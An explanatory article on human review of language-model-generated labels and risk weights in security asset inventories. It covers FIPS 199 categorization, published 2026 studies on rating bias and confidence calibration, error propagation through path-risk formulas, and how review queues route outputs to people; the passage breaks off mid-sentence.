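# Human review of AI-generated labels and risk weights in security asset inventories

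## What a security inventory records and where people check it

A security asset inventory is an organization's record of the systems, data, keys and components it must protect. An entry usually combines facts that a scanner can read from a device, such as its network address, with a judgement about how much the item matters. People used to make that judgement, but some organizations now let a large language model propose it, either as a label (a category such as "critical" or "personal data") or as a risk weight (a number, usually from 0 to 1, for an asset's importance, resistance to attack or exposure). People then check some or all of the proposals, in an arrangement called a hybrid loop. Few researchers have measured how often the people in such a loop get an inventory wrong, so much of the evidence about this kind of checking comes from security operations, software vulnerability scoring,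 knowledge graph checking and medicine.

### What rests on the inventory

*Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, advises operators of power plants, pipelines and waterworks to start with an organized, regularly updated list of what they own, because without one they do not know what they should be protecting. It names 14 fields to collect first. Nearly all are factual, such as manufacturer, model and open ports, but "asset criticality" requires judgement, because an asset counts as critical when its failure or compromise would have the most significant impact on the organization.

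Several decisions depend on entries like these, including what to patch first. In June, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires US federal agencies to rank their security updates by four factors: whether the asset is exposed, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage a successful attack allows. Agencies must also identify and tag their publicly exposed assets. Deadlines run from 3 to 60 days, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The trade publication CyberScoop reported that at one large agency CISA analysed, 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day window and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. If the inventory wrongly lists a server as unreachable from the internet, its owners may take weeks to fix a flaw that attackers can use today.

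Organizations can also use the inventory to decide on access controls and encryption. In an exercise with oil and gas companies, CISA assigned the strictest measures, such as separate network segments and access by job role, to high-criticality assets, and only basic measures to low-criticality ones. Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2026), in *Data Classification Practices*, a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), expect data labels to help organizations control access and choose which data to move first to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. They ran commercial labelling tools over 25,884 synthetic files, and one tool marked 12,431 of them "Privacy High". The project excluded error handling and data checking during labelling, so the count is evidence that the tools can label many files, but little evidence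 of how many labels were right.

### Labels and risk weights

A label puts an asset in a class, while a weight places it on a numeric scale so that software can rank assets or combine their risks. *Full-Stack Knowledge Graph and LLM Framework for Post-Quantum Cyber Readiness* (Erlemann, Morris and Sathe, 2026) describes a system that uses both. The system maps an organization's servers, certificates and keys as a graph of connected items, and a language model gives each server a "business weight". The prompt ties the weights to classes: 0.9 to 1.0 for mission-critical systems such as authentication servers, 0.6 to 0.8 for important operational systems, 0.3 to 0.5 for standard infrastructure, and 0.0 to 0.2 for development and test environments.

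In the same system, a cryptographic key gets a resistance score instead of a business weight. A 2,048-bit key for RSA, a widely used encryption method, is labeled "vulnerable" and scores between 0 and 0.3, while post-quantum algorithms score 0.9 or more. An asset that runs several algorithms takes the lowest of their scores, on the weakest-link principle. A reviewer has to distinguish the two scales, because a high resistance score is reassuring, while a high business weight is a reason for more protection.

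Data fields also get both a label and a risk weight. Newhouse and colleagues describe an example policy that labels a customer's name and birthdate "Privacy High" and the number of support tickets the customer has opened "Privacy Medium". One of the tools they tried, from IBM, also computed a "criticality score" for each file based on the importance of the data in it.

### How officials classified by hand

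NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), or FIPS 199, sets out how US federal officials rate the harm that would follow if a type of information lost its confidentiality (someone discloses it without authority), integrity (someone alters or destroys it) or availability (people cannot get at it). They rate each loss "low" if the adverse effect would be limited, "moderate" if it would be serious, and "high" if it would be severe or catastrophic, such as major financial loss or loss of life. The rating does not take into account how likely an attack is.

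A system normally holds several types of information, and the highest value decides:

level of the system for one kind of loss = the highest level for that loss among all information types on the system

One of NIST's worked examples is a power plant's control system. Its sensor data have no confidentiality requirement but rate high for integrity and availability, and its routine administrative data rate low on all three. Taking the higher rating in each category makes the system low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because a leak of information about the control system itself would do more damage than a low rating reflects. Reviewers in a hybrid loop are also expected to use their expertise to correct mechanical results.

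Under the highest-value rule, one information type rated too high can raise the whole system's rating, but a type rated too low lowers it only if that type should have set the maximum. If officials overrate and underrate types equally often, systems with many information types will tend to be overrated.

*Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories* (SP 800-60; Stine, Kissel and colleagues, 2008) sets out the procedure for categorizing a system. The mission and information owners list every information type on the system. A security officer picks a provisional level for each, usually from a catalogue whose mission-related part covers 98 types. Senior security staff and the owners then review these levels against the organization's circumstances, adjust them and record their reasons. Finally, a group that includes the chief information officer assigns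 the system's category. The system's overall level is the highest of its levels for confidentiality, integrity and availability. A hybrid loop replaces the catalogue with a language model and, unlike SP 800-60, does not have officials review every provisional level.

Stine and colleagues also warn that a wrong category either wastes security resources through over-protection or puts important operations at risk through under-protection, and that such mistakes compound across an organization. They want officials to revisit each category at least every three years, or sooner after a significant change. NIST has updated the catalogue itself more slowly. In *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), an early draft of the catalogue's replacement, NIST was still asking for comments on a new list of information types and had not yet assigned provisional levels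 to them.

### Why teams turned to language models

A procedure built on meetings of owners and officials suits an agency with a few dozen systems. *AI Native Asset Intelligence* (Engelberg, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a single snapshot of a production environment with 131,625 resources of 178 types from 15 vendors. At one minute per resource, a reviewer would need about 2,200 hours, more than a working year, and the environment would have changed long before the review was finished. Erlemann and colleagues run their validation queue every 30 seconds to keep up with newly discovered assets, far more often than a review every three years.

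Ordinary software can keep that pace, but its fixed rules have trouble with variety and context. *Asset Discovery in Critical Infrastructures* (Coppolino, Iannaccone and colleagues, 2025) argues that variety is a problem at industrial sites, where devices 20 to 30 years old run beside modern ones and many use a manufacturer's own protocol. Existing tools often cannot tell similar controllers apart. A language model can combine evidence from manuals, configuration files and network traffic, although the paper supports this only with a proof of concept on a test bed. Context is the harder problem. Engelberg and colleagues compare a production database that holds the authoritative record of customer transactions with an identical one that developers use for testing. The production database matters far more, but its technical settings may not show this.

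Experts are also scarce. Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, note that many software teams have few security specialists or none. They had 12 safety and security experts on a forestry-machinery project try a language model for risk assessment. The experts found it useful for first drafts and for catching omissions, but they did not trust it to work unsupervised and wanted it to ask an expert to verify its work when needed. Each expert spent only 10 to 15 minutes with Llama 2 7B, a small model far behind those of late 2026, so their distrust is weak evidence about current systems. Designers have since tried to build systems much like the one the experts wanted.

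### One item's way through the loop

Suppose a scan finds a new login server. In the system of Erlemann and colleagues, 18 scanning modules collect domain records, open ports, certificates and known vulnerabilities. Software merges duplicate findings and links the server to the certificates and services it uses. The AI model then receives a short profile of the server and returns a business weight. It also labels a link, such as "this server uses this certificate", valid or invalid and gives a confidence between 0 and 1.

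A routing rule then determines which outputs a person reviews. Erlemann and colleagues send an item to the review queue if the model's confidence is low, if its answer conflicts with that of a rule-based check, or if the asset ranks as highly critical, for instance with a business weight above 0.8. Outputs that meet none of these conditions, called auto-accepted items, can enter the inventory without human review. The login server, with a weight of 0.95, goes to the queue. If the model had mistaken it for a test machine and given it a weight of 0.1, that weight would not have sent it to review.

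A member of the security team examines each classification in the queue and confirms or rejects it. Changing the model's output is called an override. Because reviewers see the model's answer before making their own judgment, they may show automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for themselves.

The accepted weight then enters the graph and counts toward the organization's overall readiness score. The system also stores the model's reasoning and confidence, the reason for any disagreement, and the team's decision. An auditor can later use these records to recheck a sample of accepted items. Erlemann and colleagues also reuse past outcomes, keeping them in a cache so that the model need not evaluate the same item twice. This saves work, but a wrong answer may stay in use until new evidence or an audit leads to a correction.

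Human review happens at a different point in the system of Engelberg and colleagues. A model writes reusable queries, such as one that finds every asset an intruder could reach from a given starting point, and domain experts review each query before it is used. One approved query then applies to thousands of assets. This lets experts cover more assets in the same time, but a flaw they miss affects every asset the query touches.

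### Measuring the result: 10,000 assets

An invented inventory shows how to measure such a loop. It has 10,000 assets, of which 200 are truly critical. The model labels each one "critical" or "ordinary", with this result before any human review:

| | Truly critical | Truly ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled critical | 180 | 294 | 474 |
| Labelled ordinary | 20 | 9,506 | 9,526 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

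The 294 ordinary assets labeled "critical" are false alarms, which use up money and attention. The 20 critical assets labeled "ordinary" are missed critical assets, which go without the protection they need. Unlike an invented inventory, where the truth is given, a real one needs reference labels that people have reviewed, and experts do not always agree. Researchers often measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement two raters would reach by chance.

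The model labels 180 + 9,506 = 9,686 assets correctly, an accuracy of 96.9%, but it misses a tenth of the critical assets. A program that labelled every asset "ordinary" would be more accurate, at 98%, but would find no critical assets.

Recall and precision measure missed assets and false alarms separately. Recall is the share of truly critical assets that the model finds, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Precision is the share of "critical" labels that are right, here 180 of 474, or 38%. A reviewer who checks the assets labelled critical will therefore find more false alarms than critical assets. Among the assets labelled ordinary, only about one in 476 is a missed critical asset.

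The low precision comes mostly from prevalence, the share of items that belong to the class in question. Only 2% of assets here are critical, so although the model wrongly flags just 3% of the 9,800 ordinary assets, those false alarms outnumber the critical assets it finds. If 2,000 of the 10,000 assets were critical and the model performed just as well on each class, it would find 1,800 and raise 240 false alarms, for a precision of 88%. A precision figure from one organization is therefore a poor guide to precision in another with a different share of critical assets. The model's errors are also uncommon, at 314 in 10,000, so a person who checked labels at random would see about one mistake in every 32.

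Calibration describes how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model reports a confidence of 0.95, it is right about 95 times in 100. Good calibration on average can also hide overconfidence in one category. If the model reported 0.97 for every label in the table, it would seem almost perfectly calibrated over the whole inventory, where 96.9% of the labels are right, even though only 38% of the 474 "critical" labels are right.

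## How language models assign labels and risk weights, and the errors they make

The model's 314 mistakes in the invented inventory of 10,000 assets were assumed for the example. In a real inventory, mistakes depend on the information the model receives about each asset, who decides how its answer is converted to a number, and how later calculations use that number.

### What the model reads and returns

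To get a business weight for a server, Erlemann and colleagues give the model the server's domain name, a list of its services, a summary of its known vulnerabilities, and its network exposure. They ask for a number in one of the four bands and tell the model to consider data sensitivity, service criticality, regulation and operational dependencies. The published prompt has no field for any of these factors. A model can guess what a server is for if the domain name contains "login". If the name is "srv-117" and the server runs a web service and a database, the model has to guess whether the database holds customer records or test data.

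The framework also needs a resistance score, R, and an edge weight, p. R rates how well an asset's encryption resists quantum computers, and the model can use a table of algorithms to estimate it. The table has a "transitional" class, scored from 0.3 to 0.7, between the "vulnerable" and post-quantum classes. The edge weight estimates the probability that an attacker who controls one asset can reach another linked to it. It depends on the security controls between them, the privileges the attacker would need and the network exposure, and separate calculators help to estimate it.

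The model is Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters. It runs on local machines so that infrastructure details never leave them. A version a third of the size gave inconsistent answers in early tests, and one more than twice the size was slower and no more accurate. Erlemann and colleagues do not publish a comparison between the model's weights and weights experts would choose, so an outsider cannot tell how often the model's weights are wrong or by how much.

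### Who chooses the numbers

A model that returns a number directly also decides, in effect, what the scale means. Engelberg and colleagues take that decision away from it. Their model picks labels from short fixed lists, and software looks up the number for each label. For business importance there are five lists. The one for "environment" has three labels: development (0.3), preproduction (0.6) and production (1.0). The one for "functional role" runs from auxiliary (0.2) to core business function (1.0). Six similar lists cover the data that an asset holds. The software then combines the scores:

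importance = 1 − product of (1 − x)^w over all the lists

where x is the score from one list and w is that list's share of the total weight. If any x equals 1.0, its factor is zero and the importance is 1. Applied as written, the formula gives the maximum to every asset with the label "production", whatever its other labels are. A model that mistakes a test database for a production one therefore cancels the information in the other four lists.

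Fixed tables make a score repeatable, but somebody still has to choose the numbers in them. Engelberg and colleagues give the example of a storage bucket that anyone on the internet can write to, where each upload starts a program. With the settings they use for illustration, the bucket scores 0.925, in their "critical" range. With the baseline settings from their evaluation, and the labels and everything else unchanged, it scores about 0.66, which is "medium". They acknowledge that they set the weights by hand and had no record of real incidents to test the scores against.

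Unal and Celiktas (2026), in *Automating Cyber Risk Assessment With Public LLMs*, took their weights from experts instead. They asked 101 security professionals to rank 19 factors that make a successful attack more likely and 12 that make it more harmful. People find it easier to put factors in order than to give each a percentage, and the rank-order centroid formula turns the order into weights. It takes the average of all the sets of weights that would be consistent with the ranking. For M factors, the one in place k gets

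w(k) = (1/M) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/M)

With three factors, the formula gives weights of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. With 12, it gives the top factor 0.2586 and the ninth 0.0321. Unal and Celiktas report these two weights for loss of confidentiality and technical impact, and remark that the first is about eight times the second. However, the experts only ranked the factors. The formula would have produced the same eightfold gap even if they had thought confidentiality barely more important than technical impact, as long as the order was the same.

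The model's job in this system is to read a vulnerability report and a description of the asset, and to pick one option for each factor, such as "fully patched" or "no patch". Each option has a severity between 0 and 1. Software multiplies severities by weights, adds them up separately for likelihood and impact, and averages the two totals. Unal and Celiktas tried this on 15 scenarios, 12 of them based on real incidents, and compared two models with the median score of ten senior analysts:

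| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the experts' median | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Correlation of the rank orders | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Average distance from the median (scale of 0 to 10) | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Average bias | −0.15 | +0.56 |
| Same option chosen in repeated runs | 97.4% | 98.2% |

The models took under four seconds per case, and the analysts took about six minutes. Both models are old as of late 2026, so speed and agreement have probably improved since. The analysts had to use the same form, options and weights as the models, so the close agreement between them shows that a model can fill in the form much as an expert does. The agreement is not evidence that the form measures risk well, and an analyst working without it might have reached a different score.

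Gemini's scores in the table correlate almost perfectly with the experts' scores but are on average more than half a point too high, a bias that a team checking only the correlation would miss. This bias could account for most of Gemini's average distance from the median.

### Missing context

Models make some errors because their input lacks the facts needed to reach the right answer. *Organizational Context for the Enterprise Security Brain* (Yavin, Zadok and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two storage buckets with the same configuration, both flagged as publicly readable. One holds images for a website, so the warning is noise. The other holds payment exports, but no public route reaches it and a manager has signed a document accepting the risk for a temporary project. The facts that distinguish the two buckets are not in their technical settings but in policies, tickets and chat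 messages, or are known to someone who hasn't written them down.

In *LAsset*, Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of omitting such information in chip design. Their system uses GPT-5 to list the parts of a chip that need protection, such as the register that holds an encryption key. It can read the design's source code alone or together with the written specification. For an open-source processor with 302 assets on the reference list, it found 272 (90%) using both documents and 235 (78%) using the code alone. It raised 59 false alarms either way. Without the specification, the system therefore missed 37 more assets, and reviewers are least likely to notice this kind of error because nothing marks the missed assets as security-relevant.

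Stronger models also lose accuracy when the prompt lacks information about the asset. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark in which models recommend maintenance for industrial equipment, includes a short expert description of each asset in the prompt. Without the description, the accuracy of three models fell by 8.6 to 10.2 points, and the strongest of them, Claude Opus 4.6, lost nearly as much as the others. Choosing a repair is a different task from judging importance, so the size of the drop may not carry over to inventories. But even a capable model very likely cannot reconstruct site-specific facts from general knowledge when it labels an inventory.

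One remedy is to collect the missing facts and give them to the model. Yavin and colleagues, who work for the same security vendor as Engelberg and colleagues, built a system that extracts statements about assets from a company's policies, audit reports and architecture documents. It recovered 80% of the 1,355 statements in their reference set, and 87% of what it extracted was correct. In tasks where a documented finding was out of date, an agent that could search these statements and query live data detected the conflict between the two 97% of the time. The test did not cover facts that nobody had written down.

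A model can also lack context that the organization has on file. Meulien (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Context-Aware Orchestration Framework for Vulnerability Prioritization*, a master's thesis written with the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, compares two ways of retrieving this context. To judge a vulnerability at the bank, a system has to look up the flaw, then the servers it affects, then each server's compliance record. In one design, a fixed program performs these lookups before the model writes anything. In the other, the model selects which lookups to make and may stop after the second. Its answer would then name the right servers and look complete, although the model had no evidence about their compliance.

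Meulien reports 98.4% accuracy for the fixed design and 90.0% for the free one, on 14 questions. The gap is weak evidence of how often models skip lookups, because Meulien injected errors such as skipped steps and dropped records into both systems, at rates configured separately for each. Without the injected errors, both had perfect scores. The thesis is better evidence of the kind of failure to look for.

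Finally, a model may give too little weight to a relevant fact even when the prompt states it. Unal and Celiktas described a server with a severe flaw that was kept in a vault with no network connection, and a scanner warning that was plainly a false positive. GPT-4o and Gemini still scored these cases at about 8.6 out of 10. The scores fell to between 3.6 and 5.4 only after the researchers added explicit rules for isolated machines and false positives. But the same rules slightly worsened results in the 15 ordinary scenarios, raising GPT-4o's average distance from the experts from 0.40 to 0.61 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.65.

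### Listing too much

A model asked to find every asset that matters tends to return a long list. Hasan and colleagues noticed this in GPT-5 and added three filters. First, the system drops any candidate asset for which the model cannot describe a plausible attack. Next, the candidate must match at least one entry in a public catalogue of hardware and software weaknesses. Finally, the model criticizes and revises its own list.

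For the 14 chip components with detailed counts, the reference lists contain 133 assets. The model proposed 177 candidates, and the filters removed 20. Of the 157 left, 121 were on the reference lists and 35 were not, a precision of about 78%. (The published figures do not account for the other one.) Twelve reference assets were missing from the final list. The filters may have left so many apparent false alarms because all three rely on the same model that made the list, and a model that can give a reason why a signal might matter can usually also describe an attack on it.

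Some of those false alarms may be real assets. For part of their test, Hasan and colleagues used a reference list published by other researchers, which they argue omits real assets. They give the example of two constants in a circuit that computes SHA-3, a standard way of producing a fingerprint of data. An attacker who altered the constants would corrupt every result. Hasan and colleagues therefore prefer to report recall. They give it as 93.21% over 21 components, but their counts of 148 assets found and 15 missed come to 90.8%.

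Hasan and colleagues wrote the reference list for the processor themselves and then cross-checked it with chatbots, including GPT. LAsset also runs on a GPT model, so the list and the system may overlook some of the same assets, and those would not count as misses.

### Errors that lean one way

Several studies found that models' rating errors tend to be in the same direction, so they cancel out less in a total than random errors would. The most detailed of these, *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026), tested eight models on 240 reports from "bug bounty" programmes, in which companies pay outside researchers for reporting flaws. Each flaw gets a severity between 0 and 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and the study compared the models' scores with those on which the vendor and the researcher had agreed.

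The best combination of model and prompt put 49.58% of the reports in the right severity class. Always answering "medium" would have been right for 39.17%. Changing the prompt made little difference for the large models, and further training on similar reports raised the best small model's accuracy only to 56.25%. Feng and colleagues regard that figure as optimistic because they chose the training settings using the test set. Depending on the prompt and model, 45% to 91% of the scores were too high. The models almost never labeled minor flaws correctly. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly identified more than one of the 25 reports in the "low" class.

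To find out why, Feng and colleagues read the models' explanations for four reports closely. They describe three distinctions that the CVSS rules draw and the models missed:

- Possible and demonstrated harm. One report showed that an attacker could overwrite files, and mentioned that this might allow further attacks. The agreed score included no loss of confidentiality, because the flaw disclosed no data. Every model that gave a usable rating put the loss of confidentiality at "high".
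- Large harm and harm that crosses a security boundary. CVSS has a separate setting, "scope", for attacks that get from one security authority into another. Its rulebook gives the example of a flaw in Microsoft Word that exposes all of a computer's system files, and rates the scope as unchanged. All eight models answered that it had changed.
- Unknown facts and the worst case. When a report left out a detail, such as who could reach the vulnerable function, the models often noted the gap and then assumed the more dangerous answer.

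The evidence for the general upward lean comes from 240 reports, but the evidence for its three explanations comes mainly from four, so those causes are plausible but have not been measured. Most of the models were also old. In a small follow-up, Claude Opus 5.5, a current model at the time, made no arithmetic mistakes and answered the Word example correctly, though it may have memorized the answer from the rulebook. It still inflated one score. The report said that a user's e-mail address could be changed without a password, and the model inferred a full account takeover that the reporter had never claimed. It scored the flaw 6.1, then 4.2 after the researchers rearranged the report to separate observed effects from claimed ones. Two published human scores for this flaw are 3.5 and 8.1, so whether the model scored it too high or too low depends on which human score is right.

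Language models may confuse possible harm with demonstrated harm less often in asset profiles than in bug reports. People write bug reports to persuade, and their reward may grow with the severity, whereas an asset profile only lists ports and software versions. The models' tendency to fill gaps with the worst case probably carries over more easily, because labeling a server unimportant requires evidence that nothing important depends on it, and a network scan rarely provides that.

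An inflated rating does more damage when software passes it on to other assets. In *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits*, Muth and Margraf (2026) had several models rate the protection needs of business processes as "normal", "high" or "very high", following the method of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Compared with the office's worked example of a company, their system extracted assets from documents well but showed limitations in assessing protection needs. In this method, software gives each application and server the highest rating of any process that depends on it, so rating one process too high can raise the ratings of all the assets it relies on.

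Models sometimes lean toward lower ratings. Engelberg and colleagues let a model revise the severity of individual security findings using information about the asset. Among the assets with a revised finding, none had been in the lowest score band before, and 53% were in it afterwards. No asset moved into the top two bands. Many of those reductions may well be right, since security tools are notorious for exaggerating trivial problems, but the study had no incident data or expert ratings to check them against. A model that lowers severities too readily misses critical assets.

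Designers partly determine whether a model's ratings err high or low when they decide how it should treat missing or ambiguous data. Unal and Celiktas instruct the model to choose the more severe option whenever the evidence is ambiguous. Engelberg and colleagues give data of unknown sensitivity a score of 0.0 and data known to be of low sensitivity 0.25, so a database that nobody has classified counts for less than one known to hold only low-sensitivity data. Reviewers need to know which convention their system follows so they can decide whether to check the high ratings or the low ones more closely.

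### Is 99% accuracy enough?

runZero's *AI in CAASM*, an undated article on the management of "cyber asset attack surfaces", argues against using models for this work at all, for two reasons. The first is that nobody can easily check the output. A programmer can see at once whether a model's code compiles, but no such test exists for a claim about a device, and users can't see how the model got from the evidence to its answer. The second reason is scale. Organizations keep millions of asset and vulnerability records, and in a group of 1,000 workstations only one may be exposed to attackers. A tool that is 99% accurate could easily be wrong about that one, and runZero concludes that it may leave an organization worse off than having no tool.

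runZero sells a rival way of building inventories, and it also advertises AI features of its own. It offers no measurements, either of models or of its own product. Its first objection nonetheless identifies a real difficulty. No alarm sounds when a business weight is 0.3 and should be 0.9. The mistake can sit in the inventory until an auditor or an intruder finds it. Part of the evidence is also suspect from the start, because some of the text in an inventory, such as device names and service banners, can come from machines that the organization has no reason to trust.

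The objection about scale is weaker, because it compares the model with perfection. In an inventory of 10,000 assets, 99% accuracy means 100 wrong entries, but a scanner with fixed rules also makes mistakes, and without a model many organizations would have no importance ratings for most of their equipment. The objection is strongest for facts that a scanner can read directly, such as whether a port is open, because a model's guess there only adds risk. No scanner can read whether a database matters to the business, so a person or a model has to judge that. The harm from 100 errors also depends heavily on which assets they concern.

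### How one wrong number spreads

The formulas of Erlemann and colleagues make it possible to work this out. They consider the routes an attacker could take from an entry point to one of the organization's most valuable assets. For a single route, when the analysis covers the whole system:

path risk = (product of the edge weights p) × (product of (1 − R) for every asset on the route)

Suppose that the route leads from an internet gateway through an application server to a customer database. Both links have an edge weight of 0.8, and the three assets have resistance scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The path risk is

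0.8 × 0.8 × (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.32

Now suppose the application server supports a new post-quantum algorithm but still accepts an old RSA key as well. By the weakest-link rule its score should be 0.3. If the scan misses the old key, the server may get 0.95, and the path risk becomes

0.8 × 0.8 × (0.8 × 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.023

A single wrong entry has made the route look 14 times safer. If the model had made the opposite mistake and scored the server at 0, the lowest possible value, the path risk would have risen only to 0.46. Because the formula multiplies, rating one asset or link as almost perfectly safe can bring the path risk close to zero, but rating it completely unsafe cannot raise the risk above what the other assets and links allow.

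The error then affects the figure that managers see. Erlemann and colleagues divide the organization's total exposure by what it would be if every R were 0, and convert the result into a readiness index from 0 to 100. If this were the only route, the index would be about 50 with the correct entry, but it is 96 with the wrong one.

A real network has many routes, which can reduce the effect of the error or increase it. For each target, the framework calculates the chance that at least one route succeeds. With two separate routes like this one, the correct risk is 0.54. An error on one route lowers the calculated risk to 0.34, because the other is still open. If both routes run through the same misjudged server, the calculated risk falls to 0.05. Errors are therefore most damaging on shared components, such as a login server or a certificate that many systems use.

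This path formula, which Erlemann and colleagues intend for networks of a few hundred assets, does not use business weights. For larger networks they use an approximation that adds up all possible routes, counting long ones less, and multiplies every link into an asset by that asset's business weight. If a model mistook the login server for a test machine and gave it a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.95, the contribution of each route passing through the server once would be divided by 9.5, so a wrong weight that is harmless in a small network can be serious in a large one.

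Engelberg and colleagues designed their formula to prevent effects of this size. In their baseline settings, the system's conclusions about an asset's importance can together multiply its exposure score by no less than 0.8 and no more than 1.2. A completely wrong judgement of importance can therefore change the final score by a factor of 1.5 at most. The same limit applies to correct judgements, even for an asset the company cannot do without.

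### An error that rule and model can share

The resistance table's entry for 4,096-bit RSA is questionable. Erlemann and colleagues rate it "transitional", with a score of up to 0.7, and rate 2,048-bit RSA "vulnerable". But they begin their paper by saying that RSA will become vulnerable once large quantum computers exist, and they make no exception for long keys.

Doubling the key length makes RSA far harder to break with an ordinary computer but helps much less against a quantum computer. Shor's algorithm, the quantum method for factoring large numbers, needs a bigger machine and more time for a longer key, but the extra effort grows only moderately. The "transitional" label can be defended because shorter keys would probably be broken first, which gives some extra time. But an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and wait for the bigger machine to decrypt it.

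This affects the readiness index. A route with three assets that all use 2,048-bit RSA keys and each score 0.2 has an index of 49. If the organization replaces the keys with 4,096-bit ones and each asset now scores 0.5, in the middle of the "transitional" range, the index rises to 88. Despite the expense and the higher score, the organization still depends entirely on RSA, which it will have to replace.

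The framework's checks are poorly suited to catching this. They send an item to a person when the model and a rule disagree, among other reasons, and here the two may well agree. The prompts tell the model to consider key size, and much security writing from before the quantum threat says, correctly for its time, that longer RSA keys are safer. A model that has learned this advice would confirm the table's rating with high confidence. The mistake would then apply to every 4,096-bit key in the inventory. Someone would have to check the table itself to find it, because a reviewer who looked at one of these keys would see that the model and the rule agree.

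## Which outputs reach a reviewer

Designers of a hybrid loop have to choose which outputs people will check before anyone knows which are wrong. They commonly use three signals: low confidence reported by the model, disagreement between validators (two models, or a model and a fixed rule), and high stakes. Low confidence and disagreement should indicate outputs that are likely to be wrong. High stakes indicate assets for which an error would do serious harm, regardless of the model's confidence.

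### The review queue in one deployed system

Erlemann and colleagues use all three signals, in a design they adapted from earlier work on checking scientific knowledge graphs. For each proposed link between two assets, the system takes a majority vote over the model's answers to reduce random variation. The link then goes to the review queue under any of these conditions:

- The model's confidence is below 0.7, for links to cloud providers and to VPN services (which give staff encrypted remote access), or below 0.5 for other links.
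- The model contradicts the scanner or a fixed rule.
- The asset has a business weight above 0.8, or a separate importance score above 0.9 that marks it as one of the organization's "crown jewels".

The threshold of 0.5 is very low for a yes-or-no question. A confidence of 0.4 in "valid" implies that "invalid" is more likely, so the model should have answered "invalid". A consistent model would therefore almost never output a confidence below 0.5, and the low-confidence trigger would hardly ever fire for ordinary links.

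In production, the system validated nearly 4,000 links. Erlemann and colleagues report a "validity rate" of 99.6%, an average confidence of 94.6%, and a disagreement rate of 0.4%. Disagreements required human review, so people reviewed about 16 links.

These figures show that the queue was short, but not that the accepted links were right, because the paper describes no independent check of them. The two percentages add up to exactly 100, so "valid" may only mean that no validator objected, in which case the 99.6% is just the acceptance rate. Erlemann and colleagues say that security considerations prevent them from publishing detailed results, so they may have made checks that they didn't publish.

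The average confidence also conflicts with a literal reading of the 99.6%. A well-calibrated model with an average confidence of 94.6% would be wrong on about 5.4% of links, or about 216 of 4,000. Either the model was much more accurate than its confidence scores implied, or "valid" does not mean "correct". Sixteen links is also surprisingly few for a system that is supposed to send high-criticality assets to people, since a busy login server alone could have more. The stakes trigger seems to have fired rarely, or the published count leaves out the links it sent to reviewers.

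### When the model decides what is important

The stakes trigger uses a business weight assigned by the same model that the reviewers are supposed to check. It can therefore catch assets that the model overrates, but not critical assets that the model underrates, such as the login server mistaken for a test machine.

The other triggers offer little protection here. The published prompt for business weights doesn't require a confidence level, and the paper describes no rule table for them like the one for encryption algorithms. The crown-jewel score could serve as a check on the business weight, since it is supposed to account for data sensitivity and regulation. However, Erlemann and colleagues present the business-weight prompt as their prompt for identifying crown jewels, so both scores may rest on the same guess.

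A stakes trigger would be more reliable if it used facts that the model did not supply. The asset's owner may have declared it critical, or officials may have put the system in a high-impact category under FIPS 199. The graph also records how many other assets depend on a server. If 300 services log in through a machine labeled as a test machine, a reviewer should look at it whatever its risk weight.

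### What a stated confidence is worth

Low confidence is useful for routing only if a model is less confident when it is wrong. In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli (2026) tested this for 33 models, including Gemma 3 12B, the model Erlemann and colleagues use. Each model answered up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100.

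The AUROC, a standard measure of such a signal, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The models averaged 0.697 and the best reached 0.806, but Gemma 3 12B scored 0.505. If its confidence is equally uninformative about servers and certificates, a queue of its least confident answers would contain about as many errors as a random sample of the same size.

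These results may not apply to asset inventories, because exam questions are a different task and Cacioli found that results did not carry over even between two ways of asking for confidence. When asked only whether to keep or withdraw an answer, Gemma 3 12B withdrew its wrong answers more often than its right ones. A designer using this model might therefore get a better signal from a keep-or-withdraw question than from a confidence number.

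Where the threshold is set also matters, because models' confidence scores cluster near the top of the scale. In the MMLU test, the median model gave a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of the questions. For 24 of the 33 models, nearly all wrong answers had a confidence above a threshold of 50.

Small models that can run on an organization's own machines seem especially prone to overconfidence. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), Cacioli found that seven such models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, stated at least 95% confidence on an average of 91.7% of trivia questions. Two of the seven, including Gemma 2 9B, never stated less than 50% confidence in more than 500 questions, although they answered roughly a quarter or more of them wrongly. A rule that sent only answers below 50% confidence to a reviewer would have missed all of those errors.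 The average of 94.6% that Erlemann and colleagues report fits this pattern, but it would also be reasonable if most of the links were easy to judge.

Larger models can do better. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished four-option questions to 15 models and computed the Brier score, the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

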